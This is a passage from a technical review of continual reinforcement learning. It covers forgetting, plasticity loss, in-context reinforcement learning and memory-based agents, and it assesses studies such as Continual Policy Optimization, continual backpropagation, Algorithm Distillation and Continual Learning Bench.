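To find out why plain training worked, Hu and colleagues replaced one part of the recipe at a time on LIBERO-Spatial. Adding four fifths of NBT to the final average gives the average success rate just after training on each task, which helps to separate forgetting from poor learning:

| Version | Before | Just after each task | At the end | NBT | Zero-shot success at the end |
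|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 56.9 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Imitation in place of reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 92.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network (12 million weights) | 66.8 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 56.9 | 40.0 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The robot learned each task better by imitation than by reinforcement learning, but it then forgot most of what it had learned.

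The other two versions are harder to interpret. The small network's NBT of 11.4 looks mild only because its success on each task was far below its starting level even just after it had practised that task, which left little to forget. The large model without LoRA also did worse after practice than before it. Unstable training may have caused the forgetting in these agents, in which case their results would be weak evidence of how well a stable version retains old tasks.

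The learning rate is a likely cause of the forgetting in the version without LoRA. Hu and colleagues trained all 7 billion weights at 0.00002, the same rate they used with LoRA. Lai and colleagues also trained every weight, but at one twentieth of that rate, and their model forgot little. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it casts doubt on whether LoRA is necessary. Testing the version without LoRA at a lower learning rate would have been fairer.

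#### Fisher energy and model size

Hu and colleagues explain the effect of model size with a measure called Fisher energy. It uses the same kind of importance values as elastic weight consolidation, together with the new task's gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights:

Fisher energy = (sum of fᵢ × gᵢ²) / (sum of gᵢ²)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and fᵢ is the weight's importance to the pre-training tasks, scaled so that the largest importance is 1. The Fisher energy is the average importance of the weights, with those that have larger gradients on the new task counting more. Suppose a network has two weights with importances of 1 and 0.01. If only the first has a nonzero gradient, the Fisher energy is 1, and even a small step can damage old skills. If only the second does, the Fisher energy is 0.01.

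The measured Fisher energy was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. Hu and colleagues argue that in a network with billions of weights, most directions of change hardly affect existing skills, so the network has many ways to learn a new task without disturbing them. That is plausible, but the scaling makes the numbers hard to compare across networks. One extremely important weight in the large model would make all the others look unimportant and lower the model's Fisher energy.

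#### The size and rank of the weight changes

They also examined how training changed each weight matrix. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a matrix changed, and the nuclear norm measures the overall size of the change:

| Version | Mean effective rank | Variation between layers | Nuclear norm | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
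| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All weights trained | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

LoRA at rank 512 changed the weights in almost as many directions as full training did, yet the model forgot almost nothing, so low rank itself is not what protects old skills. Hu and colleagues point to the variation between layers, since full training changed some layers in very many directions and others in few. A simpler explanation may be that full training changed the weights about ten times as much, as measured by the nuclear norm, which again suggests that the learning rate is the cause.

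LoRA barely limits learning here because reinforcement learning provides little information. With a single reward of 0 or 1, each episode gives at most about one bit, so the 50,000 practice episodes give at most about 50,000 bits to store in roughly 100 million LoRA weights. A demonstration specifies the right action at every step, which may explain why LoRA can limit learning more in imitation. Hu and colleagues often had to use a lower LoRA rank for models that generate continuous movements, such as Pi0.

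### A benchmark on which reinforcement learning forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. The image questions that Lai and colleagues used were two to seven years older than the model, so its pre-training data may have included them or similar ones. Luo and colleagues assembled five tasks from datasets released in 2025, covering medical image questions, shortest routes across a grid, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. Before training on the tasks, a model generally gave the correct answers a lower probability in these tasks than in the older ones.

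They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights on the tasks in this order. The table gives average accuracy for the middle size. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole answer, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method:

| Method | Just after each task | At the end | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.77% | 40.30% | 28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.34% | 48.46% | 13.6 |
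| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67% | 52.15% | 8.2 |
| GSPO | 70.07% | 55.93% | 17.7 |
| CPO | 69.73% | 67.32% | 3.0 |

Most of GSPO's loss was in route-finding, where accuracy fell from 85.85% to 43.20%. On eleven tests of other, general abilities, the original model averaged 59.5%, compared with 50.9% after GSPO and 44.9% after imitation.

These results show that models trained by reinforcement learning can forget, but they support the claim that such models forget less than those trained by imitation. The comparison isn't entirely fair to imitation, because the imitation-trained models learned to give bare answers, whereas the others reasoned step by step before answering.

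### Why a KL penalty on the new task gives no guarantee

The standard version of GRPO uses a KL penalty to keep the current policy close to an earlier one, but only on questions from the current task. The penalty can therefore slow the changes that task requires while leaving old skills unprotected.

Luo and colleagues prove a bound that uses the old task instead:

loss on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

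B is the range of the reward, H is the number of tokens in an answer, and D is the mean KL(old‖new) per token, measured on answers that the old policy writes to questions from the old task. The proof starts from the fact that average reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between whole answers, and that divergence is H times D.

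If the reward is between 0 and 1, answers are 100 tokens long and the mean KL divergence per token is 0.0001, expected reward can fall by at most √0.005, or 7.1 percentage points. With 1,000 tokens, the limit rises to 22.4 points. Guaranteeing a loss below one point at that length would require a mean divergence of no more than 0.0000002. The same argument works for a robot, with steps in place of tokens, because the world responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it. These are worst cases, and a policy can change a great deal in harmless ways.

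The penalty on current data reduced forgetting, measured by NBT, from 13.6 to 8.2 in the table above, and by a similar amount in the smallest model. Luo and colleagues are right that it also slowed learning, and the smallest model's final accuracy was lower with the penalty than without it. The evidence supports calling the penalty unreliable, but not their stronger claim that it fails to reduce forgetting.

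Luo and colleagues also describe *RL's Razor* as giving partial credit to this penalty. But Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one, and their finding concerns how far the policy moved. Drift on the new task can correlate with forgetting across many runs even if penalising that drift is a poor way to reduce forgetting.

### Protecting the weights that moved most

Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to limit the change on old tasks without storing their data. Near the old weights, the KL divergence on an old task is approximately the elastic weight consolidation penalty. Calculating each weight's importance takes extra passes through the network, so CPO uses a cheaper substitute:

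1. After each task, the program measures how far every weight moved during training.
2. In each weight matrix, it adds the 2.5% that moved furthest to a protected set (10% for the smallest model).
3. During later tasks, it adds a penalty proportional to the average absolute change of the protected weights.

Luo and colleagues argue that policy-gradient updates tend to move the weights that most affect the model's answers. They derive this for plain gradient descent but trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's updates and makes them more equal, so the derivation may not apply to their experiments.

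Their direct test is more convincing. Protecting the weights that had moved most gave a final accuracy of 67.32%, while protecting a random set of the same size gave 56.15%, hardly better than GSPO's 55.93%. The form of the penalty mattered about as much, since penalizing the squared change in the same weights, instead of the absolute change, gave only 57.36%. A squared penalty hardly resists very small changes, which can add up over many weights. A penalty on absolute change pushes back equally hard however small the change is, so most protected weights stay almost exactly where they were.

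CPO improved final accuracy by a similar amount in the largest model, from 55.56% to 67.48%, but only from 49.89% to 53.82% in the smallest. The protected set also grows with every task. At 2.5% per task, it could in principle cover the entire network after 40 tasks, but Luo and colleagues tested only five.

### Reconciling the results

Three of the experiments trained models on sequences of tasks with on-policy reinforcement learning and no replay:

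| | Hu and colleagues | Lai and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | LoRA only | All | All |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Tasks | Robot manipulation, related within each benchmark | Seven older sets of image questions | Five newer, more varied sets of image questions |
| Forgetting | Almost none | Little | Substantial |

Task similarity probably explains some of the difference. The LIBERO-Spatial tasks all involve putting a bowl on a plate, so practising one can help with the others. Luo and colleagues' tasks require different kinds of reasoning and different answer formats. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Lai and colleagues also used varied tasks, from reading text in photographs to geometry and medical images.

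LoRA may also reduce forgetting, although Lai and colleagues found little without it. Their learning rate was a fifth of Luo and colleagues', and a lower rate alone might reduce the losses on the newer benchmark. Luo and colleagues trained the full model in every run. The most informative next experiment would be to test plain reinforcement learning with LoRA on their tasks, which nobody has yet reported.

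Prior exposure is also a concern for the robot results. Before the online sequence, Hu and colleagues trained each base model by imitation on 10 to 432 demonstrations from the same benchmark. They then chose practice tasks on which the model already succeeded some of the time. On the long LIBERO tasks, the model began by succeeding about 83% of the time on both the practice tasks and the zero-shot tasks. The agents were refining behaviours they had already partly learned in joint training, which is an easier test of lifelong learning than meeting each task for the first time.

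This preparation can't fully explain the results, because the small network received 30 demonstrations and began with a higher success rate than the large model, yet it collapsed. Learning less can't fully explain the large models' low forgetting either. OpenVLA-OFT gained 37.6 points on LIBERO-Object with an NBT of 1.0, while GSPO gained about 36 points from a lower starting level and had an NBT of 17.7.

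On-policy data alone does not prevent forgetting. PPO also learns on-policy, and it forgot heavily with small networks in NetHack and in the parking study. The evidence suggests that on-policy reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than imitation, and can cause almost none when a large model refines related skills it already partly has.

If the warehouse company's arm picks up a gasket in one attempt out of three, practice can improve that skill with little risk to its other skills. If the arm never picks up a coiled hose, every attempt gets zero reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The company then has to record demonstrations and train the arm to imitate them, which brings back the risk of forgetting. Replay is worth using at that stage, even if the arm practises on its own afterwards.

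Practice also takes time. At ten steps a second, a real arm would need about six days per task to complete 10,240 episodes of 512 steps. Off-policy methods usually need fewer episodes, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not study them, so their results may not apply to agents such as WSRL.

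## Losing the ability to learn

An agent can keep all its old skills and still get worse at learning new ones, a decline called plasticity loss. Suppose the warehouse arm took six days to learn gaskets, and forty parts later it takes three weeks to learn a part that is no harder. If it still handles the earlier parts as well as ever, its NBT, the usual measure of forgetting, is zero and does not reveal the slowdown. Plasticity loss can also occur together with forgetting, as when an agent's performance collapses and further practice does not restore it.

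### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on much longer sequences of tasks than most experiments use. In one test, they paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, to make tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each pair, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks don't get harder over time, so a falling score means the network is learning less well. On early tasks, it got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th, it did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates worse.

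In another test, a network learned to classify photographs, with five classes added at a time until there were 100. At each stage, a new network started from random weights and trained on the same classes. The continuing network did better than the new ones for the first 40 classes but then fell behind, and its final accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain this, because the old images stayed in the training data.

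Dohare and colleagues also used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Experiments of this kind usually stop after 3 million steps, before the collapse would appear.

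These networks all started from random weights, and the robot's policy had only two hidden layers of 256 units. The results are strong evidence about small networks, but they don't show what happens to a large pre-trained model.

### What changes inside the network

One proposed cause is inactive units. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 0.5x − 0.8), where x is between 0 and 1. Its output and the gradient for its weights are always zero, so training can't reactivate it. When Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently, up to 25% of its units became inactive.

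Weights also tend to grow during long training, which can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.02 to stay stable in the steep direction, so the error in the flat direction shrinks by less than 2% per step.

The units' outputs can also become less diverse. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the effective rank of a layer's outputs:

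effective rank = exp(−sum of pₖ × log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the kth singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Each singular value measures how much the outputs vary in one independent direction. With four equal shares, the effective rank is 4. With shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, it is about 1.2. A layer with such a low effective rank may be good enough for the current task but provide few distinct features for learning the next task.

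The fourth explanation is overfitting to early data, which Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the primacy bias. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

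An agent can lose the ability to learn from data that is good enough to train another agent. Nikishin and colleagues showed this with an agent that performed badly because it made nine updates per step. A poor policy can collect poor experience, so they tested whether the data was at fault by giving the agent's replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance.

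The primacy bias may also help explain why policies trained offline for longer improved less online, although a log is usually far more varied than 100 steps.

Researchers do not yet know how far any of these changes causes plasticity loss. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, worsened plasticity loss even though the number of dead units, the size of the weights and the effective rank were no worse than in ordinary training. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of random variation in PPO's actions also has a significant effect. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown and uses performance as a proxy for plasticity. Counting dead units can help explain why learning has slowed, but researchers still need to measure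 how fast the agent learns.

### Replacing units, resetting networks and restraining weights

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. The program keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness:

utility = size of the unit's output × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.05 has a utility of 0.1, so it is a better candidate for replacement than a unit with an output of 0.3 and outgoing weights that add up to 1, which has a utility of 0.3. The program periodically replaces the least useful unit in a layer. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on the network's output. These zero weights also give it a utility of zero, so the program protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In the experiment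 with 100 classes, the program replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates.

This was enough to eliminate the plasticity loss in that experiment. On the 5,000th pair of ImageNet classes, the network reached its best accuracy in about 10 passes through the data, while a network with new random weights needed about 125, so it could evidently still learn and also benefited from earlier tasks. With a small added penalty on large weights, the walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps at constant friction.

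Continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting, as Dohare and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures each unit's utility only on current data. While the warehouse arm practises with hoses, a unit that matters only for boxes may have low utility, and the program may replace it. The arm would still need replay or another method to preserve its old skills.

Periodic resets are simpler. Nikishin and colleagues reinitialise the last few layers, or all of a small network, at fixed intervals and keep the replay buffer. Performance falls at each reset but usually recovers quickly, though on a real robot arm even a brief fall means dropped parts. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised a typical score from 501 to 656 for soft actor-critic, and from 569 to 762 for a method that learns from images. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. An agent that keeps little or no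 old data, such as one trained with PPO, would go back to where it started after a full reset.

*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the benefit of resets depends heavily on the interval between them. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that plasticity loss is greatest very early in training and smaller after each successive reset, which suggests resetting often at first and rarely later.

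A full reset may not help a pre-trained model. *FIRE* (2026) reports that a small language model did no better after a full reset than without one, even though it was already losing plasticity. A gentler option is to train a new network to copy the old policy before online learning. In *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, half of the new network's units stay frozen at their random starting values during copying. Over six simulated tasks, the total score after online training was 362 with no reset, 402 with a plain reset, 445 with copying and 472 with copying and frozen units.

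Penalties on the weights work continuously and need no old data. The usual one pulls every weight towards zero, while regenerative regularisation, which Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy proposed, pulls each one towards its initial value θᵢ⁰:

penalty towards zero = λ × sum of θᵢ²

penalty towards the start = λ × sum of (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

The pull towards zero preserved plasticity for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the walking robot, though, only a strong pull prevented the decline, and the robot's gait then stayed mediocre. A pull towards the initial values should preserve more diversity, because it can return a dead unit to a state in which it was active. Dohare and colleagues did not include this version in their comparison, so their results don't show whether it would match continual backpropagation.

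The formula resembles elastic weight consolidation but does not protect old skills, because pulling the weights towards their random initial values gradually erases any skill that current training does not use. For a pre-trained model, the pre-trained weights are a more sensible target.

### Evidence from large pre-trained models

Most of the evidence on pre-trained models comes from language models that predict or write text, not from agents. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and then discarded the copy.

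At first, most of the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, because the other languages helped. Eventually, every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline started right after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the starting points:

blocks of 5 billion tokens before the decline = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269

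Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, which is more than three times the size of the largest model they tested. Three small models that they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages also declined, so plasticity loss does not require a change of task.

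The estimate for a billion weights is roughly consistent with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, from different stages of its pre-training. After fine-tuning, it did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test if it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. They did not find this in a model with 7 billion weights. However, they explain the 1-billion-weight result by arguing that longer pre-training makes a model more fragile, so a change of the same size in its weights destroys more of what it knew, which is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn.

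Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, studied continued training after pre-training, which is more like the warehouse arm's situation. They trained language models on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed. They then fine-tuned checkpoints from this training on mathematics, programming and general questions. To measure how much plasticity was left, they compared areas under the loss curves:

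retained plasticity = area when starting from the original model / area when starting from the further-trained model

If the areas are 20 and 25, retained plasticity is 0.8. Models that had trained longer on PubMed learned the other tasks more slowly, although they learned new PubMed text as well as before.

Ren and colleagues trace part of the slowdown to the readout, the final matrix w that turns the network's internal features into a score for each token. The error signal g has to pass back through w to reach the earlier layers. They measure how much of it gets through:

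transmission = average of |wᵀg|² / |g|²

During PubMed training, transmission fell for the other three tasks but not for PubMed. Restoring the original readout before fine-tuning recovered part of the lost learning speed, and generally helped more where transmission had fallen further.

This is good evidence that the readout matters, but the area under the curve also depends on where the curve starts. A model that forgot some mathematics during PubMed training starts with a higher loss, which enlarges the area even if the model then learns at the normal rate. Restoring the readout may also bring back some forgotten knowledge. The score therefore mixes forgetting with plasticity loss, although the two need different remedies.

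Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, come closest to acting agents. They trained a language model with 4 billion weights to imitate solutions to mathematics problems, for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, and then used GRPO. The longer imitation gave a slightly better starting score, averaged over eight benchmarks, but a smaller gain from reinforcement learning:

| Imitation training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
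|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The repair averages the model's weights with its weights from before imitation, then resets a small fraction of neurons that made it overconfident. This restored the later gains but reduced the starting score by almost half. A robot arm repaired this way would need more practice before it could be used again.

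Liu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to serve simulated customers by using software tools. After reinforcement learning, the version with heavy imitation training scored lower than the version with moderate imitation training on retail tasks (70.3 versus 78.3) but higher on airline tasks (19.9 versus 16.1), so the evidence from tool use is mixed.

Part of the problem may be a lack of exploration. After 32 passes, the mathematics model put almost all its probability on a single next token. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, even if the network could still learn well from a correct one. A robot that imitated one grip for too long might fail to improve for the same reason. In that case it would help to make the attempts more varied, but not to replace dead units.

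There is even less evidence about large robot policies. Vision-language-action models have learned well over short sequences, but those experiments were too short to show whether the ability to learn gradually declines.

### Why ten tasks cannot settle the question

Early tasks teach features that help with later ones, and this benefit can hide a slow decline in the ability to learn for a long time. In the experiment with 100 classes, the continuing network was better than a new one for the first eight groups of five, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that training in sequence helps learning. The 83-million-weight language model was still getting faster at learning Vietnamese after 56 blocks of training. When Ren and colleagues trained a model on only three tasks in turn, they found weak plasticity loss that was hard to see in the loss curves. Even the 30 robot tasks in the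 longest sequence that Hu, Shim and colleagues tried may be too few to reveal the decline.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, so if the warehouse arm takes longer to learn to grip its tenth part than its ninth, the tenth may just be more awkward to grip. The number of tasks is a poor measure of how much a network has changed, because one task may involve a few hundred updates and another a million.

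A better test compares two copies of the agent on the same new task. Suppose the arm has learned 100 parts, and the company has kept the original pre-trained weights and never trained the arm on springs. One copy starts from the adapted weights and the other from the original ones. Both learn springs with the same algorithm, settings and amount of practice, and with fresh optimiser statistics. The results might look like this:

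| Practice episodes | Success from original weights | Success from adapted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 500 | 40% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 55% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 60% |

The adapted copy starts higher because it has learned about similar parts, but it improves more slowly and ends lower. Its average over the first three tests would still be higher, at 43% against 40%, so practice has to continue until both curves level off. The company should report the starting success, the rate of improvement and the final success separately, because the area under the curve would combine them. It should also repeat the test with other held-out parts and after different numbers of learned parts, to find out whether the gap grows.

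With reinforcement learning, the adapted copy may also learn slowly because it collects worse experience. Nikishin and colleagues' buffer swap can separate this cause from a lost ability to learn. If the original weights learn springs well from the adapted copy's recorded attempts and the adapted weights do not, the data is not causing the slow learning.

On a real arm, two runs of six days each would be too expensive after every new part, but a company could do them in simulation, or on the arm after about every twenty parts. Separate LoRA modules for each part would avoid the problem, because every module would start from the same network. If the arm uses shared weights and the adapted copy does clearly worse than the original, the company can return to the original weights and retrain them on stored data from all the parts.

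## Adapting through context and memory with fixed weights

An agent with fixed weights cannot overwrite an old skill or gradually lose its ability to learn. It can still improve with practice if its input includes a record of its earlier attempts. Suppose the warehouse arm's controller receives a list of its recent movements and their rewards with each camera image. If pinching has just failed three times, the frozen network can choose a different grip. Researchers call this in-context learning, or in-context reinforcement learning when the record includes rewards.

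An ordinary cloned policy would make poor use of such a list because it never learned to use one. The ability has to come from pre-training on data in which earlier results help predict the right action.

### Algorithm Distillation

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gets this data by recording agents while they learn:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns many tasks, each one separately. The program saves every episode, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones.
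2. It joins the episodes of each run, in order, into one long learning history of observations, actions and rewards.
3. A transformer learns to predict each action in the history from everything that came before it.

loss = −sum over steps of log P(recorded action | earlier history, current observation)

The loss is the same as in behavioural cloning, and only the data differs. Later actions in a history are better than earlier ones, so to predict the later actions well, the model has to infer from the context what the earlier attempts revealed. The context must cover several episodes because a policy hardly improves within one. By contrast, a Decision Transformer usually sees only the latest steps of a single episode and conditions its actions on a requested return.

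On a new task, the model starts with an empty history and adds each of its own attempts. Laskin and colleagues found that it improved this way in several environments, including some with rare rewards and some where it saw only images. It also needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned from. One way to speed up learning like this is to keep only every tenth episode of each training history, so that the model learns to improve in one episode as much as the original algorithm did in ten.

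The warehouse company could not use its operators' log for this, because the log only shows people who were already skilled. The company would need complete records, probably from a simulator, of agents learning to handle hundreds of different parts.

### Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do without learning histories. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) contains some recorded interactions with one task, a state from the same task, and the best action in that state. The interactions can come from a poor policy and need not show any improvement. The model learns to predict the best action:

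loss = −log P(best action | current state, recorded interactions)

Training with this loss leads to exploration, even though the loss has no explicit exploration term. If the recorded interactions leave a 40% chance that hooking is the best grip, the model minimizes its average loss by giving hooking a probability of 40%. An agent that samples its action from these probabilities tries each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. Statisticians call this rule Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling in its general form.

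Lee and colleagues tested DPT on bandits, which are choices between options with immediate rewards, and on tasks with many steps. DPT explored when it could collect its own data and acted cautiously when it had only a fixed record. They also proved bounds on its regret and showed that it can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its training data. The main drawback is that someone has to supply the best action for every training example, which is easy for a simulated bandit but requires an expert policy for a robot.

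### A bandit with three grips

Suppose the arm can pinch, hook or scoop a part. In pre-training, exactly one grip was right for each part and worked 80% of the time, while the other two worked 20% of the time. Each grip was right equally often. Now a new part arrives, and a perfectly trained DPT chooses its grips with these probabilities:

| Record so far | Pinch | Hook | Scoop |
|---|---|---|---|
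| Empty | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Pinch failed | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| …then hook worked | 5% | 76% | 19% |
| …then hook failed | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| …then scoop worked | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| …then scoop worked again | 1% | 6% | 93% |

Each row multiplies the previous probabilities by the chance of the latest result and rescales them to add up to 100%. A failed pinch has a 20% chance if pinching is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong, so equal probabilities become 0.2 : 0.8 : 0.8. Hook's success and failure then cancel out. If training succeeds, the network's output should come close to the result of this calculation, although the network doesn't carry it out explicitly.

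Algorithm Distillation and DPT could choose different actions given the same record. Suppose the learner that Algorithm Distillation imitates always tried the pinch, hook and scoop grips once each, in that order, then kept the one with the best average. After a failed pinch and a successful hook, the imitator would scoop, because scooping always came third in the training histories. DPT would most likely hook again.

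The example also shows how pre-training limits what the arm can learn. If scooping was never the right grip in pre-training, its probability starts at zero and stays there, because each update only multiplies it. A perfectly trained DPT would never scoop, even after a hundred failures with the other grips. A real network is less exact, but nothing in its training would lead it to scoop.

### Larger models on unfamiliar tasks

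In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one of the largest in-context reinforcement learning models for control, with 928 million weights. They used about 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, driving and heating buildings. To cover bad states as well as good ones, they added varying amounts of noise to expert policies, then labelled each state with the action the expert would have taken. The model follows DPT but generates its actions with a flow, since several movements may be equally good.

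The model was tested on 46 tasks held out from training, with scores scaled so that 0% matches random behaviour and 100% matches the expert. With 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations in its context, it scored 102% on driving tasks, 92% and 78% on two sets of building-energy tasks, and 100% on a set of industrial control problems. It also beat the first Vintix model (2025), which used Algorithm Distillation, on at least three of the four domains the two models shared.

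Copying demonstrations is an easier test than learning from rewards. In eight of the ten domains, the model did about as well starting with an empty context as it did with demonstrations. It did worse in the two that demand the most varied movements, one with a robot arm and one with a pair of robot hands. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that the model explores poorly.

The eight good results may depend less on in-context learning than they appear to. When the number of demonstration steps was varied from 500 to 4,000, more steps improved the score in only three domains and made little difference in the rest. On the training tasks of four domains, the model was already close to the expert in its first episode. The held-out tasks may therefore have been similar enough to the training tasks that the model had little left to learn. In a robot-arm test with the goal moved to new positions,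 the model scored 85% without demonstrations, which is better evidence of adaptation.

All 46 tasks came from the ten training domains. Each group of tasks has its own input and output layers, fitted to its sensors and movements, so the model can't run on a new kind of robot.

Language models avoid this obstacle, because a new environment needs only a description in text. But earlier studies reviewed in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) found that, without special training, they often explore badly, even in simple bandits. To address this, the paper trains a model with reinforcement learning across several episodes at a time. The trained model learned better from context in unseen environments and matched GPT-5.2. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model both to solve tasks and to update its own context between them.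 After training on sequences of four tasks, the model also did better on sequences of eight harder tasks and improved somewhat in domains outside its training.

### Language agents that write to a memory

Vintix II holds about 4,000 steps in its context and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. For an arm that makes ten movements a second, that is under seven minutes, so after an hour of handling hoses, the context would hold nothing from the arm's earlier work with gaskets. The position paper *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a frozen model with only a temporary context is not a continual learner.

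Many language agents write to files that outlast the context. After a task, the model writes down a lesson, a worked example or a skill, which may be a set of instructions or a short program. Before a later task, the agent loads some of these entries back into the context. *CLIN* (2023) was an early agent of this kind. In a text-based world of science experiments, it beat Reflexion, an agent that reflects on its own mistakes, by 23 points after repeated trials. Its notes also raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks.

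An agent can appear to learn from its memory when later tasks are easier, or fail to learn because the tasks are unrelated. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem with two kinds of task stream, for coding, web research and language reasoning. In a compositional stream, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, a software agent at the warehouse might write a function that converts order codes into part names, then need it to plan a delivery. A naive stream does not guarantee such overlap. The benchmark measures how much earlier tasks improve performance on later ones, and also tests the agent on held-out tasks.

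Good memory designs outperformed bad ones on the compositional streams, but barely did on the naive streams. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made the agents worse. An agent's success on a stream designed for reuse is therefore weak evidence that its memory will help with whatever tasks come next.

Memory sometimes transfers to related tasks. In *MUSE* (2026), a scientific coding agent solved 44.3% of 140 problems without memory and 62.1% with memory from a different benchmark in the same field. With memory from the target benchmark itself, it solved 66.4%.

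### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six streams with 301 problems in total. Each stream has a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working through it. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database that has obscure column names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. It can run up to 15 test queries per question, and a correct answer earns the fraction of queries left unused. After question 20, a simulated migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent learned is now wrong. The other streams cover software bugs, radio signals, disease studies, furniture sales and poker.

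To separate learning from existing ability, the same agent also does every problem with no memory of the others. The benchmark then calculates the share of possible improvement that the agent achieved:

normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

On the database questions, the coding agent Claude Code earned 22.05 of 40 points with memory and 8.20 without. The gain of 13.85 points was 43.6% of the 31.80 points it had missed without memory.

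Averaged over the six streams, all twelve combinations of model and memory improved. The table shows seven of them, which compare memory systems on two of the models. Reward is 0% for GPT-5.4 without memory and 100% for the best possible performance:

| Memory | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of all six streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
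| Claude Code, which compresses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
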